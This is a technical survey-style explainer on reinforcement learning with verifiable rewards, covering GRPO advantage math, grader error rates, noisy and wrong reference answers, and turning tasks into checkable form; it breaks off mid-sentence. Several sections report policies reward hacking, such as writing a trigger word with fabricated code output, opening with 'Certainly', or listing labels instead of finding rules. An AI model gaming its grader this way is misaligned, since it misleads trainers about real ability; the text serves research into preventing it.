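# Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that are hard to verify: how the reward is built and how it fails

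## How checkable rewards train reasoning, and where checking runs out

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training language models to reason. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. RLVR suits mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a final answer with a known one or run code against tests. Much of what people want from a reasoning model can't be checked this way, such as a diagnosis argued from a patient's history or useful comments on an essay. For those tasks the trainer has to build the reward some other way, and the model will learn to produce whatever that reward scores highly.

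RLVR grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second neural network, the reward model, learns from people's preferences how to score responses. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, introduced the name RLVR and replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples and trained a model with rewards based on answer matching and test suites, plus an equally weighted reward for formatting. The model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for American secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them, and it named writing as a task for which a reliable grader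 is hard to build.

### From a group of responses to an update

A step of RLVR starts with a prompt, such as a competition problem. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a group of complete attempts at it. Each attempt, including its reasoning, is a response. A grader then turns each response into a number, the reward. The grader is a checker if it is an ordinary program, such as an answer matcher, a test suite or a proof checker, and a judge if it is a language model. Many papers call both "verifiers". An answer matcher also needs a reference answer, which the trainer trusts to be correct.

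The rewards then have to become a change in the policy's parameters. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor trains an extra network to estimate how well the policy ought to do on a prompt, and judges each response against that estimate. GRPO drops the extra network and uses the average of the group. For response $i$ with reward $r_i$, in a group of $G$ responses, the advantage is

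$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times and the checker accepts two of the responses. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each accepted response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each rejected one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update raises the probability of every token in the accepted responses with weight 1.73 and lowers the probability of every token in the rejected ones with weight 0.58. Two further terms keep each update small and penalise drift from an earlier copy of the model. The formula doesn't account for individual steps, so a wrong step in an accepted response is reinforced as strongly as the rest of the response.

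For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out exactly what a group contributes, leaving aside the two extra terms. If the checker accepts $k$ of $G$ responses, the update is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in parameter space that makes the accepted responses more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the rejected ones. The multiplier $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is 0.43 when the checker accepts two of eight responses, peaks at 0.5 when it accepts half, and is zero when it accepts all or none.

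The policy learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same reward, because none is better or worse than the rest. The advantage formula gives zero divided by zero in that case, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows standard practice in setting the advantage to zero. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, and its attempts are independent, the chance that all $G$ responses are right or all are wrong is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight responses, that chance is under 1% for a problem the policy solves half the time, and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty.

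Unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Groups of eight would yield no signal on 44% of the problems, and groups of 64 would yield none on 17%. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a run in which, at the worst point, 85% of groups produced no update.

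This problem is worst on hard tasks. *T1* (2026) trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, but many of the tasks were too difficult for the agent to finish, so a reward for complete success was almost always zero. *T1* instead rewarded the agent for the number of individual checks it passed on each task, which distinguished partial progress from none. This was possible only because each task had been created with many checks. When every attempt at a task scores zero, the checker may also be at fault. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes tasks in which the reference solution and the checker made the same mistake in deriving the answer, so the checker accepted the reference and rejected every correct response.

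A broken checker like that shows why it helps to distinguish the proxy reward from the true reward. The proxy reward is the one the grader gives, and it is the only one in the GRPO formula. The true reward is what a perfect grader would give; experimenters estimate it with a stronger grader or with known answers. A false positive is a wrong response that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the proxy reward by exploiting the grader's errors, without doing the task any better. The two rewards can diverge for a long time. In one run described by Verma (2026) in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed training runs, the reward climbed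 for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Grader errors vary widely in how harmful they are, and many are fairly benign.

### Why some tasks resist checking

*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks, counts a task as checkable only if a program is almost certain both to catch errors and to accept correct solutions. Its rough test for a task description is that if two experts each wrote a checker from it, any solution that passed one checker should pass the other, which rules out descriptions like "Make this game more fun."

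In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei makes the bolder claim that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei's evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because people who build benchmarks choose tasks they can mark, so the tasks that would test the claim rarely appear. The conditions Wei attaches to the claim are more useful: agreement on what a good solution is, checks that are fast and can run in bulk, little noise, and a way to rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. A task can miss these conditions for different reasons, and the reason determines what a trainer can do about it.

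Some correct answers are merely hard to recognise. If the reference answer is "1/2" and a response gives "0.5", a checker that compares strings may reject it. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, which found that 38.5% were correct, most often with a difference of language, format or notation. Rule-based matchers recognised on average 86 to 93% of correct responses in mathematics, but only 35 to 58% on general-science questions. These figures measure part of a grader's coverage, which is the share of tasks, and of correct responses to them, that it can recognise. Coverage is almost bound to be poor for a request like Wei's "Name a Dutch soccer player", where a list of famous names helps but omits most correct answers.

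Feedback on a student's essay poses a different problem. It can be right about the grammar and miss the hole in the argument, or find the hole and explain it so badly that the student cannot use it. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), a study of automatic essay feedback, holds that no single binary rule can determine the quality of such a response. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) makes the same complaint about instructions with several requirements: under an all-or-nothing reward, a response that meets two requirements out of three earns as little as one that meets none. (Quality that comes in degrees is much less trouble when a program can measure it. The speed of a piece of graphics-card code is a perfectly good reward, since GRPO accepts any number.)

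Training on more checkable problems does not seem to supply the missing qualities. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to open-ended requests. Models trained with a verifier scored 29.9 when the training prompts were mathematics problems and 35.1 when they were web questions from many subjects. Training with a reward model gave 47.8 on the same web questions and 61.2 on chat requests. The judge may well favor the same kinds of answers as a reward model, so the gap could overstate the difference human readers would notice. Still, another model trained with the same verifier on 46 times as many web questions scored only 30.3, so a shortage of checkable data is unlikely to explain the verifier's lower scores.

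In other tasks the result is easy to check, but the trainer cares about how the policy reached it. Gupta and Joshi describe a benchmark of puzzles that ask for the rule separating two sets of labelled examples, with a checker that tested only the predicted labels. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the correct labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Whether these responses count as false positives depends on the true reward the trainer had in mind, which here was surely for finding the rule. The problem is clearer in mathematical proofs, where the task is to produce the reasoning itself and there may be no final answer to match.

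A problem can be checkable even when no one knows its answer. Wei gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons. A program can measure any arrangement the policy proposes, so no answer key is needed. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) instead distinguishes tasks that become checkable once the grader has extra context, which serves as a certificate, from tasks on which people would go on disagreeing whatever context they were given. An example of the second kind is deciding whether a doctor should tell a dying patient a prognosis that the family wants hidden. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts ethical deliberation and commonsense reasoning among the tasks that lack a ground truth for a mechanical check.

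Checking can also take too long. Wei notes that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Slow checks are a particular problem for RLVR because it needs a verdict on every response. The first *DeepSeek-R1* training run used 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million verdicts. At one minute each, those would take about ten years of machine time, which could be divided among many machines. DeepSeek-AI said it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluation was slow, even though checkers exist for it.

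Writing the checker also takes work. For computer-use tasks, *UI-Mate* (2026) requires a separate program for each task that returns 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference finished state. Its developers found these programs too laborious to write by hand, so they automated the process. They then needed another stage to check whether each program tested that the instruction had been carried out or merely agreed with the reference.

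The last difficulty is that a judge grading a hard mathematics solution without an answer key has to follow the argument, and the policy may be better at mathematics than the judge. Gupta and Joshi report that, in one case, a judge without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong responses from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. It also rejected 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. These figures come from fixed sets of responses rather than a training run, so they show the weakness but not how quickly a policy would learn to exploit it.

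Such a judge can still be useful if the model is better at judging solutions than at producing them, a difference called the generation-verification gap. The size of the gap depends heavily on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that verification helps on Sudoku, where filling the grid takes search but checking it only requires looking at each row, column and box. Verification is close to useless on factual recall, because a model that does not know a date cannot tell whether a proposed date is right.

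### What the trainer has to grade with

The reward a trainer can build depends on what there is to grade against. The best option is a version of the task that a program can check, because the check takes little compute and gives the same result every time. However, converting the task into that form may remove the part the trainer wanted. If the answer has to stay in free prose but a trusted reference answer exists, a judge can compare each response with it. This handles differences in wording but doesn't solve most of the other difficulties.

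Even when a task has no single right answer, as with essay feedback, experts can often list what a good response contains. A judge then scores the response on each criterion in a weighted list, called a rubric. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics extend rewards to open-ended tasks but make training depend strongly on the quality of the grader. Humans could do the grading, but *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) lists the expense of human annotation among the main obstacles to training in open-ended domains.

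A trainer may also have a grader that can find faults in an answer but can't confirm that it is correct. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from the observation that necessary conditions are often easy to test even when full correctness is not. A program that fails a sound unit test is wrong, but one that passes the few available tests may still be wrong, so a rejection is more informative than an acceptance. This holds for sound tests and explicit constraints. A judge told to look for errors can report faults that don't exist, so the trainer has to measure whether its rejections are more reliable than its acceptances.

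Without any of these, the trainer can derive the reward from the policy itself, by rewarding responses that agree with the majority of their group or responses in which the policy is confident. This requires no labels or experts, but it rewards a wrong answer whenever the policy's most common answer is wrong.

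## What a grader's mistakes do to training

All of these graders make mistakes, and a training run may collect millions of their grades. Some mistakes only slow the policy's learning, while others leave the policy worse than it started. Which happens depends less on the error rate than on whether the grader errs at random or in response to something the policy can learn to write.

### Random errors shrink the signal

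Suppose a grader's errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. Write $r^*$ for the true reward, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and $\tilde r$ for the proxy reward. The grader accepts a share $\rho_+$ of wrong responses (the false-positive rate) and rejects a share $\rho_-$ of correct ones (the false-negative rate). A wrong response then earns $\rho_+$ on average and a correct one earns $1-\rho_-$. One formula gives both:

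$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho_+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho_+-\rho_-$$

$J$ is Youden's J, the rate at which the grader accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that guesses at random, and negative for one that accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones. The $\rho_+$ term doesn't affect the direction of the GRPO update because it is added to every response's reward, so subtracting the group average removes it and leaves the true reward multiplied by $J$.

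Gupta and Joshi take error rates for two graders from *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025). On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, so its $J$ is $1-0-0.104=0.896$. A judge accepted 33.6% of wrong responses and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so its $J$ is $1-0.336-0.162=0.502$. If the graders' errors were random, the checker would keep about 90% of the signal and the judge about half.

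GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the cost of an error depend on how hard the problem is. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the gap between the average advantage of a correct response and that of a wrong one. For large groups it is

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{correct}]-\mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{wrong}] = \frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q=\rho_+ + J s$$

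where $s$ is the share of the policy's responses that are correct and $q$ is the share that the grader accepts. On a problem the policy solves half the time, the gap is 2.0 with a perfect grader, 1.8 with the rule checker and 1.0 with the judge. On a problem it solves one time in twenty, the gaps are 4.6, 4.3 and 1.0. The judge is much worse on the hard problem because its false positives swamp the few correct responses: about 88% of what it accepts there is wrong. Training still moves in the right direction on average, since a correct response is likelier to pass than a wrong one.

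### Above, at and below zero

Rad and colleagues use this gap to follow the share $p$ of wrong responses through training. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong response,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. When $J$ is above zero, $p$ falls towards zero, and a smaller $J$ only makes it fall more slowly; at $J=0.5$ training needs roughly twice as many steps. At zero there is no systematic change. Below zero, $p$ rises until the policy gets everything wrong.

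Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the unit tests' verdicts as correct and simulated a grader's mistakes by randomly flipping those verdicts at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| $J$ | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected | Solved after training |
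|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The runs clearly show the predicted change of direction at $J=0$. They don't settle whether noise leaves the final accuracy unchanged, as predicted, because they stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisier runs behind. The collapse at $J=-0.1$ was surprisingly fast for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that this may be because the policy wrote longer responses as it got worse. The training software gave zero to any response over the length limit, so longer responses would have added false negatives and pushed $J$ down further.

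The two graders with $J=0.3$ did not do equally well, and the one that made only false negatives was better. Rad and colleagues' analysis of late training points the other way, since it has errors dying out faster when there are no false negatives. The start of training probably explains the result. On a problem the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the formula for the advantage gap gives 1.56 for the grader with only false negatives and 0.68 for the one with only false positives. (Groups of eight narrow this difference, because most of them would contain no accepted response at all under the stricter grader.)

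These runs left out the KL penalty, the term in GRPO that penalises drift from an earlier copy of the model. With the penalty, the policy settles where the effects of the reward and the penalty balance. A smaller positive $J$ moves this balance point towards the earlier copy's error rate, so noise lowers final accuracy as well as slowing training, and training for longer doesn't recover the lost accuracy. When $J$ is negative, the penalty prevents total collapse, but the policy still ends up worse than the copy it started from.

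Some policies learn despite a lot of random grading error. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards on a share of the training questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.85% under clean rewards. In that run $J$ averaged only 0.2 and was −1 on each reversed question, so what the policy learned from the correctly graded questions must have outweighed what it learned from the reversed ones. When half the questions were reversed, $J$ averaged zero and the policy did not learn.

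Llama-3.1-8B was an exception in the same experiment. It collapsed with 30% of questions reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi list other exceptions. In one set of coding runs, reversing up to 15% of whole groups left the best validation reward within two points of the clean run, but flipping 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In another study, with a KL penalty and a fixed number of passes over the data, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. That study ran without clipping, the limit on how far one update can move a token's probability, and restoring it recovered about 6 points. So under random errors $J$ is a decent guide to the direction of learning, but the size of the loss depends on the model and the training setup.

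### Correcting for a known error rate

A trainer who knows both error rates can invert the formula for the expected reward. The backward correction that Cai and colleagues derive gives an unbiased reward, which for a 0-or-1 grader is

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r-\rho_+}{J}$$

With the judge above, an accepted response would earn 1.32 and a rejected one −0.67. The average reward is then exactly 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones. As $J$ shrinks, the rewards grow in size and vary more by chance. The trainer has to apply the correction after GRPO normalises the rewards, because shifting and scaling every reward in a group by the same amounts doesn't change GRPO's advantages.

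A forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, which the trainer can estimate during the run by having a small additional grader recheck about 10% of the checker's rejections. In an experiment with injected false negatives that depended on formatting, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with this correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers and judges, corrections of this kind gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based reward. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, describe such a correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. That seems right for random errors, because the signal already points the right way and dividing by $J$ restores its size. No one has yet tested either correction against errors that the policy can exploit.

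### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Real graders rarely make errors at random. A matcher that mishandles a certain notation does so every time that notation appears, and some judges accept almost any response that begins with a stock phrase. Egashira and colleagues call an error systematic when it depends on the question or the response. The rate of systematic errors can change during training because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them.

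They studied such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can compute the answer, so they could measure the true reward throughout training. They gave the checker one fault at a time, such as accepting any response that contained the word "python", and trained two base models for 500 steps. One of them, OLMo3-7B, is an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The table gives the percentage of new sums each model got right on one attempt.

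| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong responses at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct responses at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct responses that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
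| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models scored 20.6 and 16.2 at the same sampling temperature. Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, the true reward lags but ends near that of the clean run. In a plateau, it stops rising too early, and in a collapse, it falls. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delay, though OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker randomly rejected half of the model's correct responses. Systematic false positives caused plateaus and collapses.

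A policy can often avoid false negatives by changing how it writes its responses. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct response written in English, so it rejected nearly everything at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its responses. Both then learned the arithmetic. This works only when the checker's error depends on the response. If a checker rejects every answer to a certain kind of question, the policy can't learn anything from those questions, however it writes its answers.

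With false positives, training doesn't push the policy away from the grader's mistake. Under the "Certainly" fault, the model learned to open with that word and then mostly did the sum correctly. Soon the checker accepted nearly every response, which left almost no groups to learn from, and improvement stopped. The "python" fault was much worse because, along with the word, the model began to write Python code for the sum followed by a made-up output, and training reinforced both. These are exploitable false positives, meaning wrong responses that the grader accepts because of a trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it.

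To predict which triggers do damage, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They take all the responses that contain trigger $t$, compute the advantage $A^*$ each would have had under a perfect grader, and average:

$$C(t)=\operatorname{mean}\{A^*_i : \text{response } i \text{ contains } t\}$$

A positive value means that these responses are better than average, and a negative value means that they are worse. The researchers then trained OLMo many more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. All the phrases began in 5 to 15% of responses. Four of them show the pattern:

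| Trigger | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

"Reason step by" and "to the result" were about equally common, so they gave the checker roughly the same false-positive rate at the start. $J$ was around 0.87 for both, which would have slowed learning slightly if the errors had been random. Instead, the policy rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its prompt over and over, while the one rewarded for "to the result" used that phrase to describe its additions and stalled at 0.68. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was so rare that ordinary correct responses became dominant before the policy learned to use it. A rare phrase with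 a positive conditional advantage can still spread, because it becomes more common along with the correct reasoning around it.

Another test gives a stronger reason not to rely on the error rate. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted approximately correct answers so that it accepted errors on only one side of the true value. The new checker was strictly more accurate, since it accepted only half the range of wrong answers, but training went worse, especially for OLMo. Their explanation is that errors on both sides roughly cancel, while a one-sided tolerance steadily trains the policy to guess too high or too low.

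Small changes in how easily the policy could reach or use a trigger also affected the outcome. When "python" earned the false reward 80% of the time instead of always, training was badly delayed but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting it. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the same fault had no effect. With a perfect grader on one step in ten, runs that had plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect grader on one step in two. Even then, the policy usually kept writing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

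The faults in this study were artificial, and computing the conditional advantage requires the true reward, which a trainer on a hard-to-verify task lacks. A sample of expert-marked responses could give a rough estimate. Natural faults can be harmless. In one coding run that Gupta and Joshi describe, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on held-out problems changed by 0.20, and wrong programs that passed the tests did not become more common over 800 steps.

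### How a hack spreads between prompts

Conditional advantage treats each trigger as if the grader accepted it on every prompt. But many false positives occur only on certain prompts, as when a wrong program passes one problem's tests. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) examines what happens to these false positives when a model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

Their model has only 101,706 parameters and is trained to multiply two single digits. With 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, they could calculate the probability of every answer exactly instead of sampling. For each prompt, the checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, which kept the false-positive rate constant. They varied only how many prompts shared the same wrong answer.

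Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the probability that the model gave to accepted answers. When the grader accepted a different wrong answer for each prompt, training cut that share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 prompts, the share ended at 16.0% on average, and accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.4%. The share varied widely across the ten runs, from 2% to 56%, and the median was below the starting value. The effect was much clearer with GRPO's usual sampling in groups of eight, where the share rose by 66 percentage points when the wrong answer was the same for every prompt and fell by about 10 when it differed.

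Each prompt that accepts a wrong answer makes the model likelier to give it, and each prompt that rejects it makes the model less likely to. Because the prompts share parameters, these pushes spill over to one another. A simplified analysis by Li and colleagues predicts that the spillover favours a wrong answer when

$$u_{\text{eff}} > \bar V$$

where $\bar V$ is the share of responses the checker currently accepts. $u_{\text{eff}}$ is the share of the model's tendency to give that wrong answer that falls on prompts where the checker accepts it, weighted by how strongly the prompts influence each other. As training raises $\bar V$, the condition becomes harder to meet, so a hack can spread early and die out later. When Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the model, the number of prompts sharing the wrong answer stopped mattering.

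Errors that a checker repeats across prompts can be more important to repair than errors that differ from prompt to prompt. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors from the checker. One removed a wrong answer that was accepted on every prompt, and the other removed a different wrong answer from each prompt. Removing the shared answer led to accuracy 8 points higher at one learning rate and 38 points higher at a larger one, a difference that counting errors before training would not have predicted. A strong KL penalty did not substitute for a repair. When the wrong answers were all different, the penalty stopped training from suppressing them, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

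The researchers planted the wrong answers in the model beforehand, and each shared error was the same string every time. In a language model, a shared error would more likely be a habit, such as flattering the judge, and nobody has measured $u_{\text{eff}}$ for such a habit. The result plausibly explains why incomplete unit tests, which usually err on different programs for different tasks, did so little harm in the coding run above.

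### Wrong reference answers

The reference answer can also be wrong, even when the checker works perfectly. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute reports that policies learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Those reports relied partly on a dataset by Shao and colleagues, in which the reference answers were supposed to be a model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these answers and found 8 were correct. They then had a stronger model recheck the whole set and removed 16.4% of it, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

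Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained only on those wrong answers, scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on clean data, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two other sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

Zhu and Kang's explanation is that the policy was already likely to give the wrong answers. It earned 149% more reward on them than on the correct answers, and it kept repeating its old mistakes instead of exploring alternatives. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* observes more generally that a label affects training only if the policy can produce a response that matches it. A random flip rewards all wrong answers equally, so it strengthens no particular mistake, whereas a wrong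 reference answer taken from the policy's own output rewards the same frequent mistake every time the question comes up.

This difference in the kind of error explains much of the disagreement with Lv and colleagues, but the two groups also describe similar losses differently. Lv and colleagues called a loss of 3.8 points on MATH-500 tolerable when rewards were reversed for 40% of questions, while Zhu and Kang called a loss of over 3 points destructive when half the reference answers were wrong. The experiments used different models, so the losses aren't strictly comparable.

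On a question with a wrong reference answer, the checker rejects every correct response and accepts the wrong ones that match, so $J$ is negative if the policy ever gives the matching answer. It is close to zero if the reference is a random number that the policy hardly ever writes. Judging by $J$, random references should do less damage than wrong references that the policy matches more often. Zhu and Kang found that they did more, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score.

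Zhu and Kang tried five alternatives to standard GRPO on data with half the answers wrong. None consistently beat the standard algorithm, not even the forward correction with the true error rates supplied. Human errors also hurt training. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that were wrong. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected set than on the original. For a task with experts' reference answers, paying someone to recheck the answers is likely to help more than a more sophisticated update rule.

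### When random rewards raise the score

If a reward is unrelated to the response, $J$ is zero and the policy should not improve. But Gupta and Joshi report that in an experiment by Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

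Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which they argue amplifies whatever a policy already tends to do, even when the rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, which suits these problems, so training would make it write code more often without any information about which answers were right.

Others think the model had seen the test. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which proposed this explanation, also notes that the gains from noisy and random rewards do not transfer to Llama or OLMo. On a benchmark the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

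Another explanation is that the model was already strong at the task. Proponents of this view calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a signal, and they find gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports them with experiments on how well a model suits a task before training. Random rewards improved both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two kinds of logic problem that suited them, but did not help Llama with mathematics or either model with harder logic. Contamination alone does not easily explain this pattern. But a model can be strong on problems because it has memorised them, so both explanations could be partly right. Neither explains how a random reward brings out existing ability, and the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping, so the mechanism remains unsettled.

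Comparing a model's scores before and after training can be a badly misleading way to judge a new reward. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1, so a new reward that adds 20 points has done no better than random ones. The comparison that matters is with the same model trained on random rewards and on a reward for formatting alone, preferably repeated with another model family and on problems written after both models were released. Such evidence is scarce. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Freshly generated problems, like Egashira and colleagues' sums, at least rule out memorised answers.

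## Recasting a task so that a program can check it

Before building a judge, a trainer can try changing the task so that an ordinary checker can grade it. The policy then gets better at the changed task, but it may not get better at the original, depending on what the change removes.

### Multiple choice and hidden text

The simplest change is to supply a list of possible answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such project, Nemotron-CrossThink, which takes questions from the web on subjects such as law, physics and social science and rewrites them as multiple choice. The checker then only has to compare the chosen option with the right one.

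If the trainer wants to reward only responses that worked out the answer, guessing on four-option questions can give the checker a false-positive rate of 25%, which lowers $J$ to 0.75. With two options, $J$ would fall to 0.5. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) criticizes yes-or-no questions for this reason, since bad reasoning has an even chance of earning the reward. Lucky guesses are random errors, so they should mostly slow learning. The policy can also learn to rule out options that look wrong, which is a more lasting problem because it doesn't help when someone asks the question without the options.

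Skill at answering free-form questions doesn't fully carry over to yes-or-no questions, or vice versa. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to forecast events, it got better at free-form forecasts only when its training included free-form questions. Training on free-form questions alone did not improve its answers to yes-or-no questions, so they trained it on a mix of both.

Existing text can also supply the answers. He and colleagues describe RPT, which rewards the policy for correctly predicting the next token of a document, and a related method, RLP, in which the policy reasons before predicting and receives a larger reward the more its reasoning helps. Almost any document can be used, so training data is practically unlimited. However, a sentence can usually continue in several sensible ways, and a checker that accepts only the author's choice will reject the others. RLP's graded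 reward reduces this problem, but it still measures how well the policy predicts what a writer wrote, which only sometimes depends on reasoning.

DuPO, another method in the survey, has the policy reconstruct its original input from its own output and rewards it for how well it does so. In translation, for example, the policy would translate a sentence and then try to recover the original from the translation. An untranslated sentence would be the easiest to recover, so the trainer would also need to check that the output is in the right language.

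He et al. expect rewards from text to scale better than rewards from the policy's own confidence, because the supply of text doesn't depend on what the policy already knows. That seems right, but the converted task may still not teach the skill the trainer wanted.

### Keywords from a reference text

For an open-ended request, a trainer may have a good example response but no short answer to match. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, turn such a reference text into something a program can check. Their method is RLVRR, short for reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards. Before training, a language model picks out the reference's key points and, for each one, the keywords that carry it. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference on average. During training, a program finds the same keywords in the response and computes the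 content reward

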